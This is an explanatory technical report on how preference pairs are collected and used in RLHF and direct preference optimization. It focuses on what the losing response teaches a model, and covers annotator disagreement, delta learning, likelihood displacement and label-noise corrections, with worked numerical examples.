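# What the losing response in a preference pair can teach a model

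## How a preference pair is made and what training does with it

A large language model first learns to continue text from an enormous amount of it, and then goes through further training that shapes how it answers people. Part of that later training uses comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the training makes responses like the picked one more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some widely used methods involve no reinforcement learning, and much of the feedback comes from other models. Comparison is popular because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians.

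A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the annotator, who may be a person or a model, preferred. The preferred response is the winner and the other is the loser, though papers mostly call them "chosen" and "rejected". The winner seems easy enough to use, since the annotator preferred it. The loser is harder to interpret because a response can lose for several different reasons, and the pair rarely records which.

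### From two responses to one label

The AI company Anthropic described one of the first large collections of preference pairs for a general-purpose assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, from one model or from two, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. They could also indicate how strong the preference was. The researchers discarded comparisons at the weakest setting but otherwise ignored strength, so strong and mild preferences counted equally. A later check found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time (coin flips would give 50%). For a second dataset, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the *more* harmful of the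 two, so nobody could tell without the instructions that the response they picked is the worse answer.

Collection has since become more careful, but the resulting data has much the same form. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA had three to five people judge each of about 40,000 pairs. Each annotator gave a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they averaged the three scores and rounded the result. They took wide disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something.

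Under those rules, a pair never reaches reward-model training if the three remaining annotators disagreed about which response was better. Scores of +1, +1 and −1 average to a third, which rounds to zero, a tie, and the team left ties out of training. Any wider split across the middle of the scale breaks the two-point limit. A pair that split five annotators three to two can still reach training, but it will look unanimous because the two dissenting scores have been removed.

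Majority voting is the simpler version of this. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators read each pair of long research reports, and the majority decided the label. No annotator could declare a tie. All sixteen annotators had first matched the researchers' labels on at least 80% of a set of practice pairs. This requirement screens out careless annotators, and presumably also some careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

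Many preference pairs are judged by only one person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which needed data for estimating disagreement, reports that in many open datasets the annotators each rated a separate subset of responses. Professional annotators have supplied most labels, but Cai and Li note in *Users as Annotators* (2025) that ordinary users now contribute more and more of them. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws 6,858 comparisons of websites from Arena, a public service where users prompt two hidden models and vote, and it uses the user's vote as the "ground truth" label. Collections like *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which has 25 human ratings for each response it covers, are rare. It was built to study open-ended prompts, for which several responses may be equally valid.

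The annotator is often a model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), most of the popular open datasets for the simpler training methods now consist of pairs in which a strong model rated the outputs of other models. Some developers skip the comparison. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the winning responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the losing ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, so the label records which model wrote the text.

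### Seven users against three

The rest of this report uses one small example. Ten users ask why bread dough has to rest. Answer A is detailed, with four paragraphs on gluten, yeast and temperature, while Answer B is only two sentences long. Seven users prefer A and three prefer B.

The dataset's contents depend on who labels the pair and how their labels are combined. If all ten users label it and every label is kept, the dataset holds seven records of A winning and three of B winning. If one randomly chosen user labels it, the dataset holds a single record, which has a 70% chance of being "A beat B". If three random users label it and the majority decides, A wins in 98 of the 120 possible groups of three, or 82%. If all ten vote, A always wins, and the record is the same as if the vote for A had been unanimous.

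### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

To learn from such records, training needs an assumption that links preferences to quality. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score and makes the chance of preferring A to B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, r(x, A) is the score of answer A to that prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 2.2 between the scores gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 90%. For the bread question, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

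A reward model is a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it puts out one score for a prompt and a response. Training adjusts it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The winner is y_w and the loser is y_l. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser and large when the order is reversed. With all ten labels in the data, the average loss on the bread question is lowest at a score gap of 0.85. With only the record "A beat B", the loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Only the other pairs in the dataset and the common practice of going through the data once limit the gap in training.

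Other pairs can teach the reward model the right gap quite well. If a thousand similar questions each get one label from one random user, about 700 of those labels will favour the detailed answer, and a reward model that treats the questions alike will learn a gap near the right one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides some evidence for this. Its reward models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons gave probabilities that matched how often people preferred a response. Majority voting makes the gap too large. If three users had voted on each question and the majority had set the label, the detailed answer would have won about 82% of the questions, and the fitted gap would be 1.49.

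A dataset could also record how strong each preference was. Lambert says Meta used this information for its Llama 2 models, requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when annotators preferred one more strongly, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank. The common practice is still to reduce every rating to a winner and a loser.

### From scores to a changed model

In the original form of RLHF, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data and the language model can drift into text that scores higher than it should. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before preference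 training. A setting called beta multiplies the penalty, so a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the separate reward model is unnecessary. For any scores r, the best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Running that backwards gives the score in terms of the probabilities:

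$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\left(Z(x) \cdot \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes response y to prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the winner and the loser, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them. Z(x) cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

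$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

$$\rho_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x), \qquad \rho_l = \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

This is the reward-model loss with a different score. The model in training is π_θ, where θ is its adjustable weights. The ratio ρ_w is the probability that this model gives the winner divided by the probability that the frozen reference model gives it, and ρ_l is the same ratio for the loser. Rafailov and colleagues call β log ρ the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made a response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.

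Beta strongly affects how often the trained model writes the brief answer that three of the ten users prefer. To fit a 70% preference exactly, the two log-ratios must differ by 0.85/β. With a beta of 1, that multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3. With a beta of 0.1, it multiplies them by (7/3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800. If the reference model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained model at the lower beta would almost never write the brief one, even though the data included all ten votes and the fit was perfect.

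### One step of DPO

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single pair, a DPO step moves the weights along

$$\beta \; \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the weights must move to raise the quantity after it. So the bracket contains a push to make the winner more likely and an equal push to make the loser less likely. The factor in front sets the size. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, both implicit rewards are zero, and the factor σ(0) is 0.5 for every pair. Later it varies. If the loser's implicit reward is 2 points above the winner's, the factor is 0.88, and if the winner is ahead by 2 points,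 it is 0.12. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly get the largest steps. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this factor, the language model could degenerate.

In DPO, whether the model "ranks wrongly" depends only on how much each answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. A short answer usually has a much higher probability than a long one because it contains fewer words to get exactly right, and that difference alone does not count as a wrong ranking. The two pushes also do not guarantee that the winner becomes more likely than before. Lambert describes a common pattern in which the probabilities of both responses fall and the loser's falls further.

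With all ten labels in the data, the same factor explains why the fit stops at a gap of 0.85. Early on, every label has the same weight, so the seven for A outweigh the three for B. As the gap grows, each label for A weighs less and each label for B weighs more, until at 0.85 the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. The total push is then 2.1 in each direction (7 × 0.3 and 3 × 0.7), so the three labels for B keep the gap from growing further. By then, each label for B produces a larger step than each label for A, and a label for B made by a misclick would produce the same step as a deliberate one.

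### What a loser may be

The probabilities and the loss depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding five points to both scores changes neither, so preference data cannot show whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible. Lambert likewise notes that the winner is often only better than the alternative shown and may itself be wrong. Crowdworkers in Anthropic's project often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. Sometimes the loser really is bad. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the response "Jacob Zuma" loses to one that correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa.

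When the record says only "A beat B", the brief answer about bread dough could be any of these:

- B is worse. It gives the wrong reason for resting the dough, say.
- The label is a mistake. The annotator misread B or clicked the wrong button, and would choose B on a careful second look.
- B is equally acceptable, and the annotator picked A because the form had no box for a tie.
- Other people prefer B, as three of the ten users do.
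- B suits another context. Someone with dough on their hands may want two sentences, and the same person may want all four paragraphs that evening.

More than one explanation for why the losing response, B, lost can be true at once, since an answer can be weaker for most readers and still be the right one for a cook in a hurry. In every case, DPO pushes B's probability down by an amount that depends on beta and the model's current probabilities, not on why B lost.

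## What the contrast with the loser teaches

In the simplest of these cases, the loser really is worse. Suppose Answer B gives a wrong reason for resting the dough, and everyone who reads it carefully picks A. The developer could discard B and train the model to reproduce A, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or imitation for short. Every step makes the winner's text more likely, word by word, and no other response enters the loss. DPO keeps B and so must compute the probabilities of two responses instead of one, which is worthwhile only if B teaches the model something that imitating A doesn't.

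The contrast with the losing response, B, mainly helps show which features of the preferred response, A, mattered. A is correct, runs to four paragraphs and mentions yeast, and imitation reinforces all three features equally. If B also ran to four paragraphs and mentioned yeast but got the chemistry wrong, the contrast would single out the chemistry. If B is both short and wrong, the contrast doesn't show whether length or correctness mattered, and the model may learn to write longer responses.

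### Winners divided by losers

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model DPO arrives at if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Write π_w(y | x) for how often response y turns up as the winner for prompt x, and π_l(y | x) for how often it turns up as the loser. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

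where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one".

One can see why by looking at any two responses, a and b. If the winner and the loser come independently from their two distributions, the record "a beat b" turns up with probability π_w(a)π_l(b), and "b beat a" with probability π_w(b)π_l(a). The loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward equals the logarithm of those odds, just as a gap of 0.85 fitted seven votes against three:

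$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)} = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

The right-hand side splits into a part for a and a part for b, so the implicit reward of each response must be log(π_w/π_l) plus a constant shared by all responses. Solving for the model's probabilities then gives the formula. The argument holds even if the Bradley-Terry model does not describe the annotators accurately.

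A response that is equally common among winners and losers gains nothing from its own ratio, however good it is. A response that is 10% more common among winners gains a factor of 1.1 if beta is 1, and about 2.6 (1.1 to the tenth power) if beta is 0.1. The losers add nothing if the reference model wrote them and beta is 1, because π_l and π_ref then cancel and DPO ends up at the winners' distribution, which is also the target of imitation.

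The bread example violates the independence assumption because there are only two answers, so B loses every time A wins. Applying the formula anyway gives a ratio of 0.7/0.3 for A and 0.3/0.7 for B, which implies that training at a beta of 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by (7/3)², or about 5.4. The correct factor is 7/3, or about 2.3. At a beta of 0.1, the formula gives about 23 million instead of 4,800.

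The assumption fits much better when one model writes all the winners and another writes all the losers, as with the pairs behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, because the two models answer each prompt independently. The formula then shifts the reference model toward responses that the first model writes more often than the second. The first model has to be better than the second, but it can be worse than the model being trained.

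### Two weak answers and a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that the difference in quality between the two responses (the "delta") can improve a model even when both responses are worse than what the model already writes. They began with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, used an average of 5.9 per response. The researchers trained it on responses with two or three headings, so every example had fewer than its average.

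| Training | Bold sections per response afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitation of responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections over 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate the winning responses lowered its number of headings towards three, as expected. DPO with the same winners raised the number to 81, with nearly every word a heading. The two control runs rule out the possibility that DPO raises the number regardless of what the pairs contain.

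The ratio formula does not predict the 81, because no training response had more than three sections and π_w/π_l is undefined for a response that appears as neither winner nor loser. The model generalised from pairs in which three sections beat two to a preference for more sections, and no pair showed an upper limit. Such generalisation is useful when the feature is correctness but unwanted when it is formatting.

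To test real quality differences, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a widely used set of model-written responses rated by a stronger model, and removed every response written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. Training Llama-3.2-3B to imitate the remaining winners lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0. DPO on the same winners, each paired with its loser, raised it to 59.0. The 8-billion-parameter Llama fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with imitation and rose to 64.5 with DPO. DPO's gains over the original models were small, but its scores were 5.0 and 8.4 points higher than imitation's.

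Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference pairs used to train Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Those pairs came from large models, and GPT-4o rated the responses at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model write every winner and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write every loser, without having the responses judged. Training on the new pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original pairs. The model that wrote the winners scored only 57.5, about the same as the starting model. When GPT-4o judged the new pairs, it preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, so it considered roughly one loser in five the better answer.

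Geng and colleagues proved a result for logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model, that gives some intuition for how a student model can learn from two teachers that are no better than itself. Each teacher can be pictured as an arrow that points partly towards the ideal model and partly in a wrong direction. If one teacher is better, subtracting the worse arrow from the better one leaves an arrow that points partly towards the ideal, even if neither teacher points that way very well. The leftover errors can still undo the benefit, especially if they reinforce the student's own mistakes. With many dimensions, though, they are usually almost perpendicular to the student's mistakes, so a limited amount of training helps more than it harms.

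### Does it matter how bad the loser is?

The experiments by Pan and colleagues seem to point the other way. They started from the same Tülu model and gave each prompt five responses, which a reward model ranked from best to worst. One set of runs always used the best response as the winner and varied the loser. On the UltraFeedback prompts, the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, was 33.6 with the second-best response as the loser and 36.5 with the worst. The other set always used the worst response as the loser and varied the winner, and the score rose from 25.8 with a poor winner to 36.5 with the best. In a further comparison, widening the gap in quality between winner and loser while keeping the same winners raised the score by 0.8 to 1.4 points. Using better winners at roughly the same gap raised it by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the winner's quality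 matters most.

Much of the conflict disappears because Geng and colleagues also found that making the loser worse stops helping at some point. They made 21 datasets from all possible pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance rose with the average rating gap within pairs up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. If most of Pan and colleagues' pairs were already beyond that point, making the loser worse would do little, which would explain why swapping losers changed so little. However, the two groups scored quality on different scales, so their gaps can't be compared directly.

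Geng and colleagues found that the winner should be at least about as good as what the model already writes. Winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, still helped, but less than the quality gap between winner and loser would suggest. Above that minimum, better winners added little. The two papers do disagree on this point, since Pan and colleagues kept seeing gains as the winners improved.

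The choice of test explains part of it. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, while Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2. Going from a poor winner to the best one raised that score by 10.7 points, but raised GSM8K (school mathematics) by only 1.1 and IFEval (following precise instructions) by 0.9. A model can also reach a high AlpacaEval 2 score without strong winners. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs raised the Tülu model's score from 12.2 to 36.1, almost as high as the score from Pan and colleagues' best pairs, though it used several times as many prompts.

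The loser also matters more in Pan and colleagues' results than their conclusion implies. Imitating the best UltraFeedback responses gave a score of 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 36.5 from DPO with the worst responses as losers. But imitation left the IFEval score about where it started, at 74.1, while DPO raised it to 77.4. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, using the worst response as the loser instead of the second-best added 3.5 points, more than half the gain from replacing a poor winner with the best one. A developer with excellent winners can probably get most of the improvement in chat from imitation, and the loser probably matters most when the winners are no better than the model's own responses.

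### What else the contrast picks up

Developers have since used the method on released models, including Olmo 3. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on a programming benchmark from 67.8 to 75.1 and on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 57.6 to 62.7, but instruction following fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt with the same pairs that made the model less accurate. The problem went away when the developers changed how the model distributes words among its specialised sub-networks during DPO, so a failed run is weak evidence against the pairs.

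Some pairings do fail, however. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model to its 3-billion-parameter sibling cost a stronger model 1.3 points on a question-answering benchmark. And Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a general weakness in relying on just two models. Everything that differs between the two enters the ratio π_w/π_l, including their habits of style. If the larger model uses headings in 90% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, someone who looks only at headings can pick the winner 80% of the time. In general the accuracy is

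$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

where p_w and p_l are the rates at which the two models show the feature. More prompts do not help, because every pair repeats the same hint.

Such hints are common in practice. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the winning responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one supplied the losing responses, the winner was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. For some pairs of models, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate winners from losers almost perfectly on school mathematics problems. The judged dataset also raised a small Olmo model's average score by 4.8 points, while the two-model datasets barely changed it. Using nine models without a judge recovered some of the gain for three of the four models tested.

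This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues' results, since their recipe also worked on a larger Olmo model from the same generation, where it did as well as the judged data. They used different Qwen models to write the pairs, and perhaps those two differed less in style. Either way, a pair only marks the loser as worse overall, and the model may learn from whichever difference is easiest to pick up.

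### When the winner becomes less likely too

The pattern that Lambert describes, in which both responses become less likely, follows from the form of the DPO step. Let g_w be the direction in which the weights must move to make the winner more likely, and g_l the same for the loser. A DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l. For a small step, the changes in the two log-probabilities are proportional to

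$$\Delta_w = \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta_l = g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

The product g_w · g_l is large when the two directions are similar, which tends to happen when the responses are similar. If the product exceeds ‖g_w‖², the winner's probability falls. The gap between the winner and the loser still grows, because Δ_w − Δ_l equals ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The dot product is 2, so the winner's log-probability changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and the loser's by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap widens by 2 and the loss goes down, but both responses become less likely. Since probabilities sum to one, some other response must become more likely.

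Several groups had already noticed the pattern when Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and asked where the probability goes. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that meaning. The displacement was harmless in other runs, such as one where Llama-3-8B was taught to prefer "Yes" to "No" and probability moved from "Yes" to "yes".

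The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored how similar the two responses in each pair were, using a measure with the same form as Δ_w but built from the model's internal representations of the responses. Removing the most similar pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

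Work from 2025 suggests that this can happen often in ordinary datasets. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a pair in UltraFeedback whose winner was "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and whose loser was "Dan got coke out of the cooler". For 71% of the pairs they tested, g_w · g_l was positive, so pushing down the loser's probability also pushed down the winner's. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained on one ordinary pair, and the winner's probability rose while the loser's fell, as intended. When they took a step on many pairs at once, the probabilities of many winners fell because the pairs affected one another through related text.

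Displacement also limits delta learning. Only two of Geng and colleagues' 21 datasets made the Tülu model worse. Their winners came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and their losers from the next two sizes down. The winners and losers were all much better than anything the Tülu model wrote, and both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

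### Bounded-DPO

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the loser's term in the loss by a number slightly below one, which keeps the winner more likely but makes the gap between the two smaller. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the reason DPO's loss can be low even when the winner has become less likely. The loss approaches zero whenever the loser's probability does, almost regardless of the winner's probability.

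Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of 0.4 and the loser 0.1, and beta is 1. Training could raise the winner to 0.8 and lower the loser to 0.05, or it could lower the winner to 0.2 and the loser to 0.0001. Most people would prefer the first outcome, but its DPO loss is higher, at 0.22 compared with 0.002 for the second.

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture:

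$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best, the mixture can never fall below half of the reference model's probability, so lowering the loser's probability can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. In the example, the loss is now 0.32 for the first outcome and 0.69 for the second, and the second is no better than the loss without training.

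This also sets a lower bound on the winner's probability. As long as the loss never rises above its starting value, the ratio of the winner's probability to the mixture cannot drop below its starting value. The mixture is at least (1 − λ) times the loser's original probability, so the winner's probability stays at or above (1 − λ) times its own original value, which here is 0.2. The proof covers a dataset with a single pair, and a real dataset with many related pairs may behave differently.

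Bounded-DPO's measured gains over DPO are modest. On IFEval, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 27.2 with Bounded-DPO and 25.3 with DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter one scored 74.3 and 72.7. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so differences of this size could partly be luck. The method also protects only the winner, since its ideal solution for a single pair still gives the loser a probability of zero. That is fine when the loser is wrong but bad when it is a good answer.

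### Wrong answers in mathematics

The clearest evidence on what a bad response can teach comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer against the known solution. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had two Qwen models attempt each of 7,500 problems eight times. One version of the training used only the correct attempts and made them more likely, and another used only the incorrect attempts and made them less likely.

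In the second version, a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on its errors solved 94.0% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 93.9% when a standard method trained it on both errors and correct attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the figures were 98.0% and 98.2%. Training only on correct attempts did not improve this model. It did raise the first-attempt accuracy of the other model, which had 7 billion parameters. But with more than eight attempts per problem, that model solved fewer problems than it had before training, because its answers now had too little variety.

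Zhu and colleagues explain this by tracking where the probability goes. When training lowers the probability of a wrong word, the other possible words gain, and those that were already likely gain the most. If the model can already partly solve the problem, the right continuation is usually among them. Raising the probability of one correct attempt, by contrast, takes probability away from every alternative, including other correct methods.

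Losing responses seem to teach the most when their errors are plausible. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found on multiple-choice questions that near-misses taught a model more than obvious mistakes, and that training on right answers alone hardly made the plausible wrong ones less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a model to produce well-organised reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Using this reasoning as negative examples improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning. However, near-misses resemble the correct answer, and training on similar pairs with DPO risks likelihood displacement. The two responses probably need to differ clearly at the step where one goes wrong.

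A response with a wrong final answer can still contain correct steps. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a model that imitated 19,000 solutions with incorrect answers improved a great deal, though it ended 5 to 10% behind one that imitated correct solutions. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) even found that imitating incorrect reasoning had an advantage outside the training subject. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that imitated incorrect reasoning on general questions averaged 38.4 on mathematics, against 35.4 after imitating correct reasoning, although it did slightly worse on the general questions.

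Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tried all four combinations of right and wrong answers in DPO pairs. The model started at about 71.1% on mathematics and finished between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases. Preferring a right answer to a wrong one helped most, but even the reverse helped a little, so the final answer accounts for only part of what the model learned. Lee and colleagues attributed much of the rest to the quality of the reasoning, and found that the most useful pairs to keep were those whose responses differed widely in how well each step followed from the last.

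These results shouldn't be applied to matters of taste. A checker judges each answer separately and can pass or fail both, whereas a preference pair always produces a loser, even if both responses are excellent. A checker also gives the same verdict for every user, and making wrong answers less likely doesn't hurt anyone who wants a correct one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model kept its variety because training didn't penalize any correct method.

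In the version of the bread question where both answers are correct, seven users prefer the long answer and three prefer the short one. Lowering the probability of the short answer moves probability to other answers that are likely under the model, as it does in mathematics. But here the short answer has no error to remove, and the three users who prefer it become less likely to get it.

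## When the loser is a labelling mistake

Suppose the three users who voted for the brief answer all made mistakes. One clicked the wrong button, the other two stopped reading Answer A after its first paragraph, and all three would choose A if they looked again carefully. DPO would still fit the 70% preference in the data, although the correct figure is 100%.

Label noise consists of labels, like these three, that differ from what the same annotator would prefer after careful thought. A user who reads both answers closely and still wants the two sentences therefore adds no noise, however unusual that preference is. Many papers use the term more loosely. *ROPO* (2024), for example, counts "incorrect or ambiguous preferences" as noise and cites studies that put it at 20% to 40% of labels. Such figures may include a good deal of honest disagreement.

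### Fixed flip rates and flip rates that depend on the pair

Most corrections assume that a label comes about in two stages. The annotator first forms a careful preference, which favours A with probability p. Then something flips the label with probability ε, the flip rate. A wins in the data either when the careful preference favoured A and the label survived, or when it favoured B and the label flipped. The share of labels for A is therefore

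$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Label flips move q towards one half. If everyone prefers A on careful judgement and 30% of labels flip, q is 0.7, as in the bread data. But q is also 0.7 if 70% of users prefer A and no labels flip, or if 75% prefer A and 10% of labels flip.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that ε, the chance that a label is flipped, is below one half and the same for every pair, so mistakes are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of a mistake must depend on what the annotator is reading, and they let ε vary from pair to pair. For example, two long answers that differ in one detail are easier to mix up than a correct answer and a nonsensical one.

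If labels are flipped at a fixed rate below one half, the flips can't change which response wins more often, and someone who knows the rate can recover the preference of careful annotators from enough data. Noise that depends on the pair can be worse. If annotators usually miss an error at the end of a long answer, most labels on such pairs are wrong, and collecting more labels repeats the mistake.

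### Responses that annotators did not finish

*RE-PO* lists several causes of labelling mistakes: annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and low-effort or even adversarial feedback. Model annotators also make mistakes, such as favouring a long but factually wrong answer.

One cause of labelling mistakes is that people stop reading before the end of a response. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues gave 300 people ten preference pairs each from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each of the 1,000 pairs. The text stayed blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate which words each person had read. On average, people skipped 21.7 words of the response they rejected and 15.6 words of the one they chose, mostly near the end. They also went back to the chosen response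 in 38% of cases and to the rejected one in 25%.

It isn't clear how many wrong labels this causes. A few sentences are often enough to show that a response is bad, and stopping early produces a wrong label only if reading on would have changed the choice. In the study, annotators who disagreed with each other had read about as much (57% of the words) as those who agreed (58%). Disagreement was more common among slow readers and among people who went back and forth between the two responses, which suggests a hard choice more than a careless one. Participants also had to read through a small moving window, which is unusual, and some complained that it slowed them down.

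Overall agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The new labels matched the original ones 59% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and all annotators flipped labels independently at the same rate, 59% agreement would imply a flip rate of about 29%. But two random users would agree 58% of the time if no one made mistakes and users split 70 to 30 on every question. An agreement rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how much of the disagreement is label noise.

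### Label smoothing

The simplest correction is to trust every label a little less. Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who developed DPO, proposed this in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It borrows label smoothing, an older technique for classifiers. Write ℒ(w ≻ l) for the ordinary DPO loss with the recorded winner and loser, and ℒ(l ≻ w) for the same loss with the two swapped. The smoothed loss is

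$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w \succ l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l \succ w)$$

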